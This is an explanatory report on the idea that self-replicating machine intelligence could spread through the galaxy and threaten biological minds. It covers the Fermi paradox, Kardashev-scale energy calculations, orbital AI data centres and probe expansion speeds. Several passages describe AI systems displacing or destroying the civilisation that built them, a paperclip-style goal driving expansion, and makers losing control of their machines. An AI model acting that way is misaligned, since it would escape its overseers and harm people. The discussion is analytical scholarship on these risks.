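# Galaxy-scale expansion of machine intelligence and the threat to biological intelligence

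## What the threat is said to be

Machine intelligence, meaning a thinking system that runs on manufactured hardware, might spread from its star of origin to most of the stars in its galaxy. Astronomers, engineers and philosophers have discussed such ideas since about 1960. At first they wanted to know whether other civilisations exist, but some later came to see a danger to biological intelligence, meaning minds that evolved in living organisms, including humans. Nobody has observed such an expansion, so the case for worrying about it rests on a chain of inferences, which differ depending on who would be harmed.

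### Displacement, arrival and foreclosure

Displacement is the claim that thinking machines will destroy the civilisation that built them, or push it aside, and then spread to the stars without it. Tolley (2020), in *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures*, gives a mild form. He expects artificial minds to be the only minds aboard deep-space vehicles, to build mines and then colonies far from the Sun, and to reach other stars while the species that made them stays at home. He does not expect robots to displace people on Earth in the foreseeable future. James Lovelock, whom he cites, went further and thought intelligent robots would replace humans.

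Arrival is the claim that machines built by someone else will reach a world with living minds on it. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, describe several ways this could happen. A wave of machines could arrive at close to the speed of light and use the solar system's matter for construction. Tiny machines could already be here, dormant, and attack when humans cross some unknown threshold. A radio message could also contain a program that naive listeners run on their own computers. They consider the message the most immediate of these dangers, because it could succeed only in the short period after humans built computers and before they have advanced AI (artificial intelligence). They also rate listening for signals as riskier than sending them, since a telescope can pick up messages from a far larger volume of space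 than human transmissions can reach.

The physical wave worries them much less, because it would have to turn up at just the wrong moment. In their example civilisations lie a billion light-years apart, the wave moves at half the speed of light, and humanity needs 1,000 years to command the power of its star. They put the chance of being hit in that window at 2 in a million. (The figures as stated seem to give even less: the wave needs 2 billion years to cross the gap, and 1,000 years is one two-millionth of that.)

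Foreclosure is the claim that expanding machines would prevent other minds from ever existing by using up the planets and starlight that life would later have needed. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that humanity could be responsible, because a wave of colonisation from Earth could occupy planets where other intelligence would have evolved, whether or not the AI leading it was friendly to humans. Berezin (2019), in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*, holds that any technology visible on the scale of a star is inherently an existential risk. Turchin and Denkenberger read him as saying that the first civilisation to expand prevents all the others. Foreclosure requires no malice or malfunction, because machines that do exactly what their makers want could cause it.

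A single expansion could displace the species that built it, reach other intelligent species, and prevent others from developing. Evidence about one of these threats may not apply to another. For instance, an empty sky is evidence against arrivals being common, but it is weak evidence about displacement on Earth, because Earth's machines could be the first.

### Where the ideas came from

The oldest component of the threat comes from a 1960 paper that had nothing to do with machine minds. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, the physicist Freeman Dyson asked what a technical species would look like from far away after a long period of growth. He calculated that at 1 percent a year, population and industry grow by a factor of a trillion in about 3,000 years. By then the species would want all the light of its star. The mass of Jupiter, spread over a shell at twice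 the Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer two or three metres thick, enough to live on and to house the machinery for catching the light.

The usual name today is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output. Dyson himself used the word "swarm"; slides from the SETI Institute (2018) quote him on a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits. However the inhabitants use the energy, it must eventually leave as heat, so Dyson told astronomers to look for dark objects about the size of the Earth's orbit, at 200 to 300 kelvin, glowing in the infrared. He did not take the idea very seriously, and called it "a little joke" in a 2008 interview that Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022) recounts.

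Four years after Dyson's paper, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by whether they command the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy. In the 1960s Fred Saberhagen began his Berserker stories, about self-directing war machines that hunt down life, and astronomers later borrowed the name for scientific hypotheses. In a summary by the scientist and novelist David Brin, quoted by a reader on Centauri Dreams, we would hear no alien radio because every species died soon after discovering radio.

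That silence is the subject of the Fermi paradox. The galaxy is old and large enough for other civilisations to have spread through it, yet there is no sign of any. The physicist Enrico Fermi only asked the question, over lunch in 1950. Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II* points out that he did not doubt that others might exist, and supposed that travel between stars was not feasible or that nobody had found the Earth.

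The astronomer Michael Hart argued in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) that extraterrestrial civilisations do not exist. He started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now, and rejected four other explanations for it. He argued that travel is physically feasible, because a ship with nuclear propulsion would need only about nine times its own weight in fuel to travel at a tenth of the speed of light. He also argued that civilisations have had enough time, because crossing the galaxy would take a tiny part of its age. The idea that they came and left does not explain why nobody came earlier and stayed. His reply to the fourth explanation, that they prefer not to travel, has shaped the debate ever since. He said the preference would have to hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history, since a single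 exception would be enough to fill the galaxy.

Hart's travellers were mostly living beings, and he mentioned robots only as a speculative aside. In *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, the physicist Frank Tipler (1981) proposed sending machines instead. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician who worked out the theory of self-copying automata. The idea appealed to Tipler because the senders would pay for only a few probes, and the rest would be built from the galaxy's asteroids. He estimated that the probes would spread through the galaxy in a few hundred million years. Since no probes are here, he concluded that no one has ever sent any.

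The replies fill many columns of the March 1982 letters in Physics Today, titled *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. Frank Drake, a founder of the radio search for other civilisations, objected to "the readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". He thought a society rich enough to launch such probes would rather build cities on its oceans and gardens at its poles. Jonathan Katz wrote that no existing machine was closer to reproducing itself than an abacus. The Nadj family expected the probes to attack one another, because another probe is an easier source of refined material than a rock. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman added that uncontrolled copying could consume the galaxy and that prudent civilisations would never start it. This is probably when writers began to treat the probes as a hazard rather than as evidence.

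In *The Great Filter*, Robin Hanson (1998) asked what the apparent absence of alien civilizations implies about the human future. He listed nine steps from a suitable star system, through simple cells, complex cells, sex and tool-using animals, to the present human condition and finally a "colonization explosion". Since nothing visible has completed the list, at least one step must be extremely improbable, and he called the improbable step or steps the Great Filter. Humanity has only the last step left, so its prospects depend on whether the filter is behind it or ahead. Hanson already described the colonists as machine intelligences, weighing less than a kilogram and "easily overpowering any less developed life in the way".

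After 2000, this literature began to overlap with a separate worry about superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without hostility toward anyone, such a machine would have a use for every planet as raw material. The probe debate had lacked a reason for machines to expand that didn't depend on their makers' curiosity or ambition, and Bostrom's example supplied one.

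The astronomer Michael Garrett has proposed that AI could be the Great Filter, ending civilisations before they settle other planets. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI that outlives its makers could start its own wave of colonisation, which should be visible to us. AI can therefore explain why we see no alien civilisations only if it fails along with its makers, stays at home, or spreads without being seen. The more confident we are that hostile machines would expand visibly, the less we can treat the lack of any sign of them as evidence that they are common.

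### The four links

For displacement, arrival or foreclosure to happen on a galactic scale, machines must be able to expand, something must move them to do it, their expansion must conflict with living minds, and those minds must have no effective defence. Write A, M, C and D for ability, motive, conflict and defencelessness. The probability of the whole is

P(A) × P(M given A) × P(C given A and M) × P(D given A, M and C).

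If each link had even odds given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be one in sixteen. But machines clever enough to settle another star system unaided would also be hard to resist, so evidence that machines could do this is to some extent evidence that biological intelligence would be defenceless against them. Multiplying four separately guessed probabilities will therefore probably give too low an answer.

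**Ability.** The evidence on this link comes from engineering calculations and the theory of replication. Alex Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, traces the engineering back to a 1980 NASA summer study, which outlined a lunar factory that would copy itself, and to an early probe design whose payload was a 450-tonne robotic factory. His own group has 3D-printed electric motors and identified a way to print neural-network circuits. This partly answers Katz's point about the abacus, but motors and circuits are only components, and no one has yet built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw rock. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that partial copying, repair and a stock of spare modules would be enough. Machines would also travel more easily than organisms, because they need no food, air or society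 on the way, they can lie dormant for millennia, and the sender can lose most of them and still succeed.

Hart's reasoning is strongest on motive. Suppose 10,000 civilisations have existed in the galaxy and each, independently, had a 99.9 percent chance of never expanding. The chance that none expanded is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 20,000. But this result depends on the assumption that there were 10,000 civilisations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, find that, once scientific uncertainties are properly accounted for, it is not at all unlikely that humans are alone in the galaxy, in which case there are no other civilisations whose motives need explaining. Hart's argument does not help with displacement on Earth, because there is only one civilisation to consider and what matters is the goals of the particular machines that humans build.

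Hanson gives a different reason to expect expansion. Colonists who linger or decline to copy themselves end up outnumbered by those who do not, so later settlers will be expanders whatever the first ones wanted. He adds that this requires a society with enough internal competition for its members to act on differing views. A single AI that kept firm control of all its copies would not meet that condition. The astronomer Sergey Popov has argued that rational machines would cancel large-scale expansion if prestige and romance were the main reasons for it. Ivliev replies that insurance against disaster and the preservation of knowledge are also good reasons, and that they favour slow spread by small machines that are hard to see. Neither has data on what a rational machine would want. Population models and sky surveys can test whether easily visible expansion is common, but they are much less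 useful for testing whether expansion that is hard to see is common.

**Conflict.** *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) reports simulations in which artificial intelligence comes to dominate the Milky Way in most runs. The paper nevertheless argues that living minds elsewhere would be in little danger, since the machines would probably see an unrelated biological species as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore it or study it. This indifference is an assumption, not a result of the simulations, and it would protect only species that have nothing the machines can use. A swarm of solar collectors around an inhabited star would deprive the inhabitants of sunlight whatever its builders thought of them. Game theory bears on whether machines would attack deliberately, and the study of AI goals bears on whether they would cause harm incidentally. With foreclosure,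 the conflict is with beings who do not exist yet, and whether they lose anything by never existing is a moral question that observation cannot settle.

**Defence.** Defence against displacement means keeping control of one's own machines before they leave, so the evidence has to come from work on AI. Against arrival, much depends on warning time. If a front sets out from D light-years away at a fraction v of the speed of light, and its departure is visible, the light reaches the target D × (1/v − 1) years before the front does. From 1,000 light-years away, the warning time is 1,000 years for a front at half the speed of light, 111 years at 0.9 and about ten years at 0.99. Quiet expansion might give no warning. Turchin and Denkenberger mention one defence that might work against a fast front, which is for humanity to send out its own wave first and use up the raw materials that an alien wave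 would need to copy itself. Humanity would then prevent any life that would have arisen later on those worlds.

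## Measuring civilisations by energy: the Kardashev scale

In *Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1964), Kardashev wanted to work out how far away a radio telescope could detect another civilisation. The distance depends mostly on how much power that civilisation can put into its transmitter, so he sorted civilisations into three types by power. Type I was close to the Earth's level at the time, which he put at 4 × 10¹² watts (W). Type II commands the output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ W for the Sun. Type III commands the output of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ W for the hundred billion or so stars of the Milky Way.

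A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the range at which a given antenna can detect it grows with the square root of the transmitter's power. On Kardashev's figures, a Type II civilisation has 10¹⁴ times the power of a Type I. If both put the same share of it into broadcasting in all directions, the Type II signal can be detected from 10 million times as far away. An antenna that could just detect a Type I civilisation one light-year away would therefore detect a Type II civilisation at 10 million light-years, four times the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. Kardashev expected engineers to be able to build antennas of 100,000 square metres within two decades, and thought these would detect any Type II or III civilisations that existed. He suggested that two newly discovered radio sources, CTA-21 and CTA-102, resembled artificial transmitters. CTA-102 turned out to be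 a quasar, the bright core of a distant galaxy.

Writers now usually use Type I to mean a civilisation that commands all the power available to its planet. For the Earth, that is roughly the sunlight that reaches it, 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W. The astronomer Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, puts world energy production in 2024 at 20.16 terawatts (TW, or 10¹² W). Humanity therefore already met Kardashev's own definition of Type I in 1964 and now produces about five times the power it requires, but only about one part in 8,600 of what the current definition requires.

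### Sagan's formula

Kardashev's types are so far apart that almost any real civilisation would fall between them. In 1973 Carl Sagan filled the gaps with a continuous rating,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is the power in watts. The formula puts Type I at 10¹⁶ W, Type II at 10²⁶ W and Type III at 10³⁶ W, round numbers that differ somewhat from Kardashev's. Each step of 0.1 in K means ten times as much power. For humanity, P is about 2 × 10¹³ W, whose logarithm is 13.3, so K = (13.3 − 6)/10 = 0.73. A civilisation that used a millionth of the Sun's output would have 3.8 × 10²⁰ W, whose logarithm is 20.58, and a K of 1.46.

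| | Power (W) | K | Multiple of human power in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev's figure for the Earth, 1964 | 4 × 10¹² | 0.66 | 0.2 |
| Humanity, 2024 | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 | 8,600 |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.46 | 19 million |
| The whole Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| Kardashev's figure for the galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3.16 | 2 × 10²⁴ |

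Because the rating is logarithmic, small differences in K represent large differences in power. A machine civilisation at 1.46 would be almost halfway from Type I to Type II on the scale, but would use only a millionth of its star's light. That would still be 19 million times the power humans use now, and more than 2,000 times the sunlight that falls on the Earth. If power matters in a conflict, machines could be overwhelmingly strong long before they dimmed their star noticeably.

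A civilisation far below Type II could also do harm without conflict. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. A civilisation that intercepted only that light would be at K = 1.12, and would end nearly all life on the Earth's surface. A search that finds no Type II civilisations therefore gives little reassurance, because weaker ones could already do everything that displacement or arrival requires.

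### The growth forecast and the speed of light

Kardashev also estimated how long humanity would take to move from one type to the next. He assumed that power use grows by 1 percent a year, which doubles it about every 70 years. At that rate, multiplying power use by a factor F takes ln F / ln 1.01 years. Going from his Type I to Type II, a factor of 10¹⁴, would therefore take about 3,200 years, and going from Type I to Type III, a factor of 10²⁵, would take about 5,800 years.

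The first of these figures is at least physically possible, since a star and its planets are only light-hours across. The second is impossible because it leaves only 2,600 years to take over a galaxy about 100,000 light-years wide. Even at the speed of light, ships that left the Sun at the start of that period would have travelled only 2,600 light-years by the end, and a circle of that radius covers about 0.3 percent of the galaxy's disc. They could not have reached the stars outside that circle, let alone built collectors around them.

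Exponential growth runs into this difficulty even at a slower rate. Suppose a civilisation uses the full output of every star it reaches and expands outward at a constant speed v. After t years it occupies a sphere of radius vt, and the number of stars inside grows as (vt)³. Its power use then grows by a fraction 3/t per year, whatever the speed. That is 1 percent a year after 300 years and 0.1 percent after 3,000. The real rate would be lower because the galaxy is a thin disc. Once the expansion has passed through the top and bottom of the disc, the number of stars grows only as t², which gives a growth rate of 2/t. A civilisation could sustain 1 percent for longer by sending ever faster ships, but only until they approached the speed of light.

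This weakens one common reason for expecting galactic expansion, that a growing economy will eventually need the energy. Other stars cannot sustain exponential growth for long, and a colony a thousand light-years away cannot relieve an energy shortage at home. Growth is a good reason to build a swarm around one's own star, but filling a galaxy requires some other motive, such as insurance against disaster or Hanson's competition among colonists, which drives expansion whether or not it benefits the home star.

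Kardashev came to doubt that advanced civilisations would spread. In 1980 he replied to the astronomer Iosif Shklovsky, who found it strange that no "shock wave of intelligence" had reached us. Kardashev suggested that a supercivilisation might gain nothing by occupying more space and might prefer to keep analysing information and looking for new laws of physics.

### Sixty years of energy data

Gurovich tested the assumption of 1 percent growth against world energy figures for 1965 to 2024. Power rose from 4.95 TW to 20.16 TW, whereas growth of 1 percent a year would have raised it to only about 9 TW. When he let the rate vary, the best-fitting exponential curve grew by 2.01 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.94 to 2.08. A straight line rising by 0.244 TW a year fitted equally well. Both models account for 98.7 percent of the variation in the data, and they did not differ significantly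 in a standard statistical comparison.

If its energy use grows linearly, humanity will take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years to match the Sun's output, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. With exponential growth, it would get there in about the year 3547. Gurovich rejects the exponential path as well, citing Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam's result that waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable in less than about a thousand years. Since neither path leads to Type II, he concludes that Dyson swarms are unlikely to be common, and that this may be why surveys have not confirmed any.

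The rejection of 1 percent is sound but does little for this conclusion, because the observed rate is higher and would bring Type II nearer. Kardashev had also chosen 1 percent as a cautious figure for the very long run. As Gurovich points out, the 1964 paper also cites a forecast of 3 to 4 percent for the following sixty years, which was too high. The interval around 2.01 percent is probably too narrow, as he concedes, since each year's figure depends heavily on the last. (Compounding from the first year to the last gives about 2.4 percent, well outside it.)

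The stronger claim, that energy growth is "sub-exponential", does not follow from his results, because the data are consistent with both curves. One of his arguments against the exponential is that it cannot account for years such as 2009 and 2020, when energy use fell, but a rising straight line cannot account for them either. His case against exponential growth therefore depends on the heat limit, which applies to industry on a planet's surface. At 1 percent growth a year, today's energy use of 20 TW would take about 910 years to equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Long before that, humans would have to stop increasing their energy use or move it off the planet, for example to a Dyson swarm. Gurovich accepts that expansion beyond the home planet could restore exponential growth, and this report is concerned with such expansion.

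He also says that three independent arguments count against Type II: his statistics, the heat limit, and work by Jacob Haqq-Misra and colleagues showing that no civilisation can capture its star's light with perfect efficiency. The first two are not independent, because the statistics need the heat limit to rule out the exponential curve. Imperfect efficiency hardly matters on this scale, since a swarm that used only a fifth of the Sun's light would have a K of 1.99.

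Gurovich's proposed replacement, B = P/H, divides the world's power (P) by the computing rate of the Bitcoin network (H). Bitcoin's computers compete to solve a puzzle by trying enormous numbers of hashes, short codes calculated from blocks of data, and the network's total rate is public. B is measured in joules per hash. It fell by about fourteen orders of magnitude between 2009 and 2024, and Gurovich would redefine Type II as the point where B approaches the lowest value that physics allows.

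This measure of civilisations has serious problems. World power use rose by only about 30 percent over those years, so nearly all of the fall in B comes from the growth of Bitcoin. Some of that growth came from better hardware and some from more machines, but doubling the number of identical machines would almost halve B without any gain in efficiency. The numerator also includes the energy for every car and steelworks on Earth, so B does not measure the energy used per hash. A civilisation that had never invented Bitcoin would have no rating. If mining became unprofitable and people switched the machines off, the rating would collapse although nothing else about civilisation had changed. Gurovich acknowledges this risk, and also that other measures of computing would give different histories.

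### What machines could do with the power

The idea behind the proposal, that computation has a minimum energy cost, is well established, and for machine intelligence it is more useful than K alone. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing the Sun's output by it gives

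3.8 × 10²⁶ W / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second.

All of humanity's power in 2024, spent the same way, would allow about 7 × 10³³.

These are ceilings, and real computers are far below them. A single Bitcoin hash takes many irreversible steps, each using at least Landauer's minimum energy. In principle, a reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could do more with the same energy. Landauer's limit also doesn't give the number of bit erasures a thought requires. A rough comparison with the human brain avoids that problem. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so if a machine mind of human ability needed the same, the Sun could power about 2 × 10²⁵ such minds, or more than 2 × 10¹⁵ for every person now alive.

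Colder machines could do more computation with each joule, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. A joule could erase ten times as many bits at 30 kelvin as at 300 kelvin. But a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the colder machine would need 10,000 times the area to radiate the same power. At 300 kelvin, a shell that radiated the Sun's whole output from its outer face would have a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, close to the distance Dyson chose. At 30 kelvin, the radius would be 170 times the Earth's distance, more than five times as far out as Neptune.

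Machine minds could use energy on this scale, which adds to the case that they threaten biological intelligence. A biological population would probably struggle to use 10¹³ times its present power, since its numbers grow slowly and each member needs only so much food, heat and transport. Machine minds could turn extra power directly into more copies of themselves or faster thinking, and would run out of uses for it much later, if ever, though they might not want to use it this way.

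### What the scale leaves out

A high K is not evidence of high intelligence. A steelworks that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million human brains, but it does no thinking. Kardashev and Sagan both knew that energy was an incomplete measure, and Sagan wanted a second index for how much information a society holds. Gurovich writes that neither of them quantified this, but Sagan did propose a scale of letters from A to Z, each standing for ten times as much information as the one before. He rated the Earth of 1973 at 0.7 H, with the number measuring energy and the letter measuring information, but only the number caught on.

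The formula also leaves out efficiency. If one civilisation's computers are a thousand times as efficient as another's, the two can have the same K while one does a thousand times as much thinking. The less efficient one would have to raise its K by 0.3 to make up the difference through power alone. A civilisation could also become more capable while its rating fell. In 1998 the cosmologist John Barrow proposed ranking civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate, and on that scale the most advanced might use very little energy. If machines developed in that direction, their spread would be the quiet expansion that Ivliev expects.

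Several of the revisions that Gurovich reviews challenge the assumption that civilisations keep growing. Valentin Ivanov and colleagues argued in 2020 that present searches can find only civilisations that share our belief that more is better. Haqq-Misra's group worked out ten scenarios for the next thousand years of human technology, and growth continues in only four. Three settle at zero growth, two have collapsed, and one oscillates. These counts don't measure how likely each outcome is, but the scenarios show that a coherent future need not involve moving up the Kardashev scale.

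The scale's most important omission for assessing the threat to biological intelligence is a civilisation's goals. A civilisation that used its star's whole output to protect living worlds would have the same K as one that used it to make paperclips. The scale therefore bears mainly on ability, the first of the four links. It gives a rough idea of what a civilisation could do to its neighbours, but not of whether it would have a motive to harm them or whether conflict would occur. Some people treat climbing the scale as a goal in itself, which is a moral position that has to be defended on moral grounds.

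### A million data centres in orbit

In January 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio links, to launch up to a million satellites carrying computers for AI. SpaceX called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

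SpaceX's constellation of a million orbital data centres would be a very small step up the Kardashev scale. The satellite that Musk presented in June supplies its computers with 120 kilowatts continuously and 150 at peak, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). A million of them would use 0.12 TW, which is 0.6 percent of what humanity uses now and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output. This would raise humanity's K by less than 0.0003. The design has grown since then, and New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* gives a peak electrical power of 250 kilowatts. Even if every satellite ran at that level all the time, K would rise by only 0.0005.

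The FCC approved the plan, with conditions, on 25 November 2026. SpaceX had asked to be excused from the usual deployment deadlines, but the order sets four. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists them as one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. SpaceX can lose the authorisation if it misses them. It must also file a final debris plan before placing any satellites above 600 kilometres. TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world* explains that the decision covers only backup radio links and emergency control, since the satellites will communicate mainly by laser.

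Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) reports that Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin also has an application for orbital data centres before the FCC, and the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Google is exploring the idea. Amazon, whose satellite network competes with SpaceX's, told the FCC that SpaceX's plan was a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". About 17,000 satellites are working in orbit today, so a million would be nearly sixty times as many.

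The main engineering doubt, here as throughout this subject, is waste heat. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, and in a vacuum the satellite can only lose that heat by radiating it. The June design has up to 110 square metres of radiator. Musk has said that an aluminium radiator in space can shed 1,300 watts per square metre, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX до 2028 року може мати на орбіті дата-центри для ШІ потужністю* (2026). That makes 143 kilowatts, enough for the 120 kilowatts that the computers draw continuously. By August the average had risen to 175 kilowatts, but Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* also gives larger radiators, of about 158 square metres, which would shed 205 kilowatts at the same rate. The November figures in New Atlas are harder to reconcile, because they combine a peak of 250 kilowatts with only 110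 square metres. It is unclear, though, whether Musk's figure is for one side of the radiator or both. If it is for one side, 110 square metres can shed 286 kilowatts, enough even for that peak. But the radiators would then have to run at about 116 °C, compared with about 54 °C if the figure covers both sides, and the hotter coolant would make it considerably harder to keep the chips working.

Engadget doubts that the most advanced chips are a good choice for orbit, where radiation can disrupt them, and considers Musk's 2027 date for the first launches optimistic. In the filing for its stock-market flotation, SpaceX gives 2028 as the earliest date, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. Hanna Ziady of CNN reports in *US authorises SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centres* that SpaceX warned investors in another filing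 that the technologies are "unproven" and may never be commercially viable. The costs depend on whether Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, makes launches much cheaper.

The American Astronomical Society has also warned that heat from the satellites' computers would add to the infrared background seen by ground-based telescopes, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). Dyson told astronomers to look for this kind of radiation from other civilisations, and a small amount of our own could make it harder to find.

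If the million satellites were built, energy use would still have to double about 52 times to reach Type II. That would take about 3,600 years at Kardashev's growth rate of 1 percent a year, or about half a century at one doubling a year, so the timing depends mainly on how fast the builders can multiply their equipment. TechSpot gives the satellites' computing power as roughly 70 kilowatts per ton. At that ratio, enough of them to use the Sun's whole output would weigh about 5.5 × 10²⁴ kilograms, or nine-tenths of the mass of the Earth. Rockets could not launch that much from the ground, and the asteroid belt contains less than a thousandth of it, so the builders would have to take planets apart or design much lighter machines.

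## Engineering calculations: how fast machines could fill a galaxy

A starship with a human crew must carry a habitat. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) imagine a ship that holds a number of couples, a life-support system, a large database and a factory. It would count as a self-replicating probe, since the crew could have children and build more ships. But it would weigh thousands of tonnes, could accelerate only gently, and would probably run into social trouble on the way. A machine avoids these problems. It could also settle at almost any star with asteroids or comets to mine, whereas organisms need a habitable planet or must build a substitute.

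Some of the 1982 letters in Physics Today argued for organisms as interstellar travellers. Jonathan Katz thought anything like a modern computer would break down on the journey, and asked what evidence there was that machines could do better than people. Eric Jones and Barham Smith, of the Los Alamos laboratory, expected human migrants to follow close behind any sophisticated probe, and cited simulations in which humans filled the galaxy within 100 million years. Organisms and machines have both had enough time to fill the galaxy, so the advantage of machines is mainly that they are lighter, cheaper and can stop in more kinds of places.

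### Tipler's 300 million years

Tipler assumed in 1980 that a species interested in interstellar communication would eventually build a self-replicating machine about as intelligent as a human. He wrote that such machines, using the rockets of the time, could explore or colonise the galaxy "in less than 300 million years" (quoted in Williams, 2023, *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?*).

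The figure depends on the speed Tipler used, which differs between sources. In his 1982 reply in Physics Today he gives 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light (0.0001c). At that speed a probe would need a billion years to travel 100,000 light-years, even without stopping. Drake's letter in the same issue gives 100 kilometres a second, and a Tipler passage on the quotation site Quotewise gives 0.0003c, or 90 kilometres a second. At 0.0003c the trip would take about 330 million years, so the bound is probably based on the faster speed.

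Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, shortened the time to 100 million years, but his probe takes 40,000 years to reach the nearest star. At that speed, again about 0.0001c, it would cover only some 10,500 light-years in 100 million years. The argument still holds despite this error, because even a billion years, roughly the time needed to cross the galaxy at that speed, is only a tenth of the galaxy's age.

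Drake's main objection was the cost. He thought nobody would pay for a result 100,000 years away, so the probe would have to arrive within about a century and travel at roughly 0.1c. A craft of hundreds of tonnes at that speed has about 10²¹ joules of kinetic energy, so launching it at 10 percent efficiency would take 10²² joules, which he estimated to be a century of American energy production. Tipler replied that the energy would come from thermonuclear fuel, not the power grid. He estimated that the slow probe would cost 3 to 30 billion dollars and the fast one 10¹⁴ dollars, and he expected the cost of the fast probe to fall a thousandfold in 400 years if raw materials kept getting cheaper.

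The Sun emits 10²² joules in 26 microseconds, so a launch that would bankrupt a civilisation like ours would use almost none of the energy available to the owners of a Dyson swarm. This is a better answer to Drake than a forecast of prices over 400 years, which is not worth much.

The probes' ability to copy themselves saves much more time than speed does. Bjørk (2007), in *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*, simulated 8 probes that each carried 8 smaller ones and could not reproduce. Travelling at 0.1c, they took 292 million years to explore about 4 percent of the galaxy. Cotta and Morales (2009), in *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes*, found that 4 such probes would need about 12 billion years to cover a quarter of the galaxy. They also call Tipler's 300 million years over-optimistic because his probes would consume so much mass, an objection that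 goes back to Sagan and Newman. This objection applies to probes that copy themselves without restraint, and whether builders could control their copies is a separate question.

### The speed of an expansion front

An expansion front is the moving boundary of the region that an expanding civilisation has reached. Suppose that each probe travels a distance h at speed v, and then spends a time T building copies before they leave. Each hop moves the front forward by h and takes h/v + T years, so the speed of the front is

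v_front = h / (h/v + T).

If ships travel 10 light-years per hop at 0.1c, and each hop includes 500 years of building, a hop takes 100 + 500 = 600 years. The front moves at about 0.017c and crosses 100,000 light-years in 6 million years. If the ships are ten times slower, at 0.01c, a hop takes 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 years and the crossing takes 15 million years, only two and a half times as long.

The time to cross a distance D is the flying time, D/v, plus the building time, D × T/h, where v is the speed of the ships, T is the building time at each stop and h is the length of each hop. At 0.1c, the ships spend 1 million years flying and 5 million building. Doubling their speed would save half a million years, while halving the building time at each stop or doubling the length of each hop would save two and a half million. Flying takes longer than building only when the ships are slower than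 h/T, which is 0.02c in this example. Well above that speed, faster ships save little time, and even at the speed of light the crossing would take 5.1 million years. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) solves the same relation for the speed of the ships. With these hops and building times, a front moving at 0.015c needs ships that fly at 0.06c, and one moving at 0.019c needs ships that fly at 0.38c.

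| Ship speed | Hop (light-years) | Building time (years) | Front speed | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2c | 10 | 500 | 0.018c | 5.5 million years |
| 0.1c | 10 | 250 | 0.029c | 3.5 million years |
| 0.1c | 10 | 500 | 0.017c | 6 million years |
| 0.01c | 10 | 500 | 0.0067c | 15 million years |
| 0.01c | 100 | 1,000 | 0.0091c | 11 million years |
| 0.001c | 10 | 500 | 0.00095c | 105 million years |
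| 0.0001c | 10 | 500 | 0.0001c | 1 billion years |

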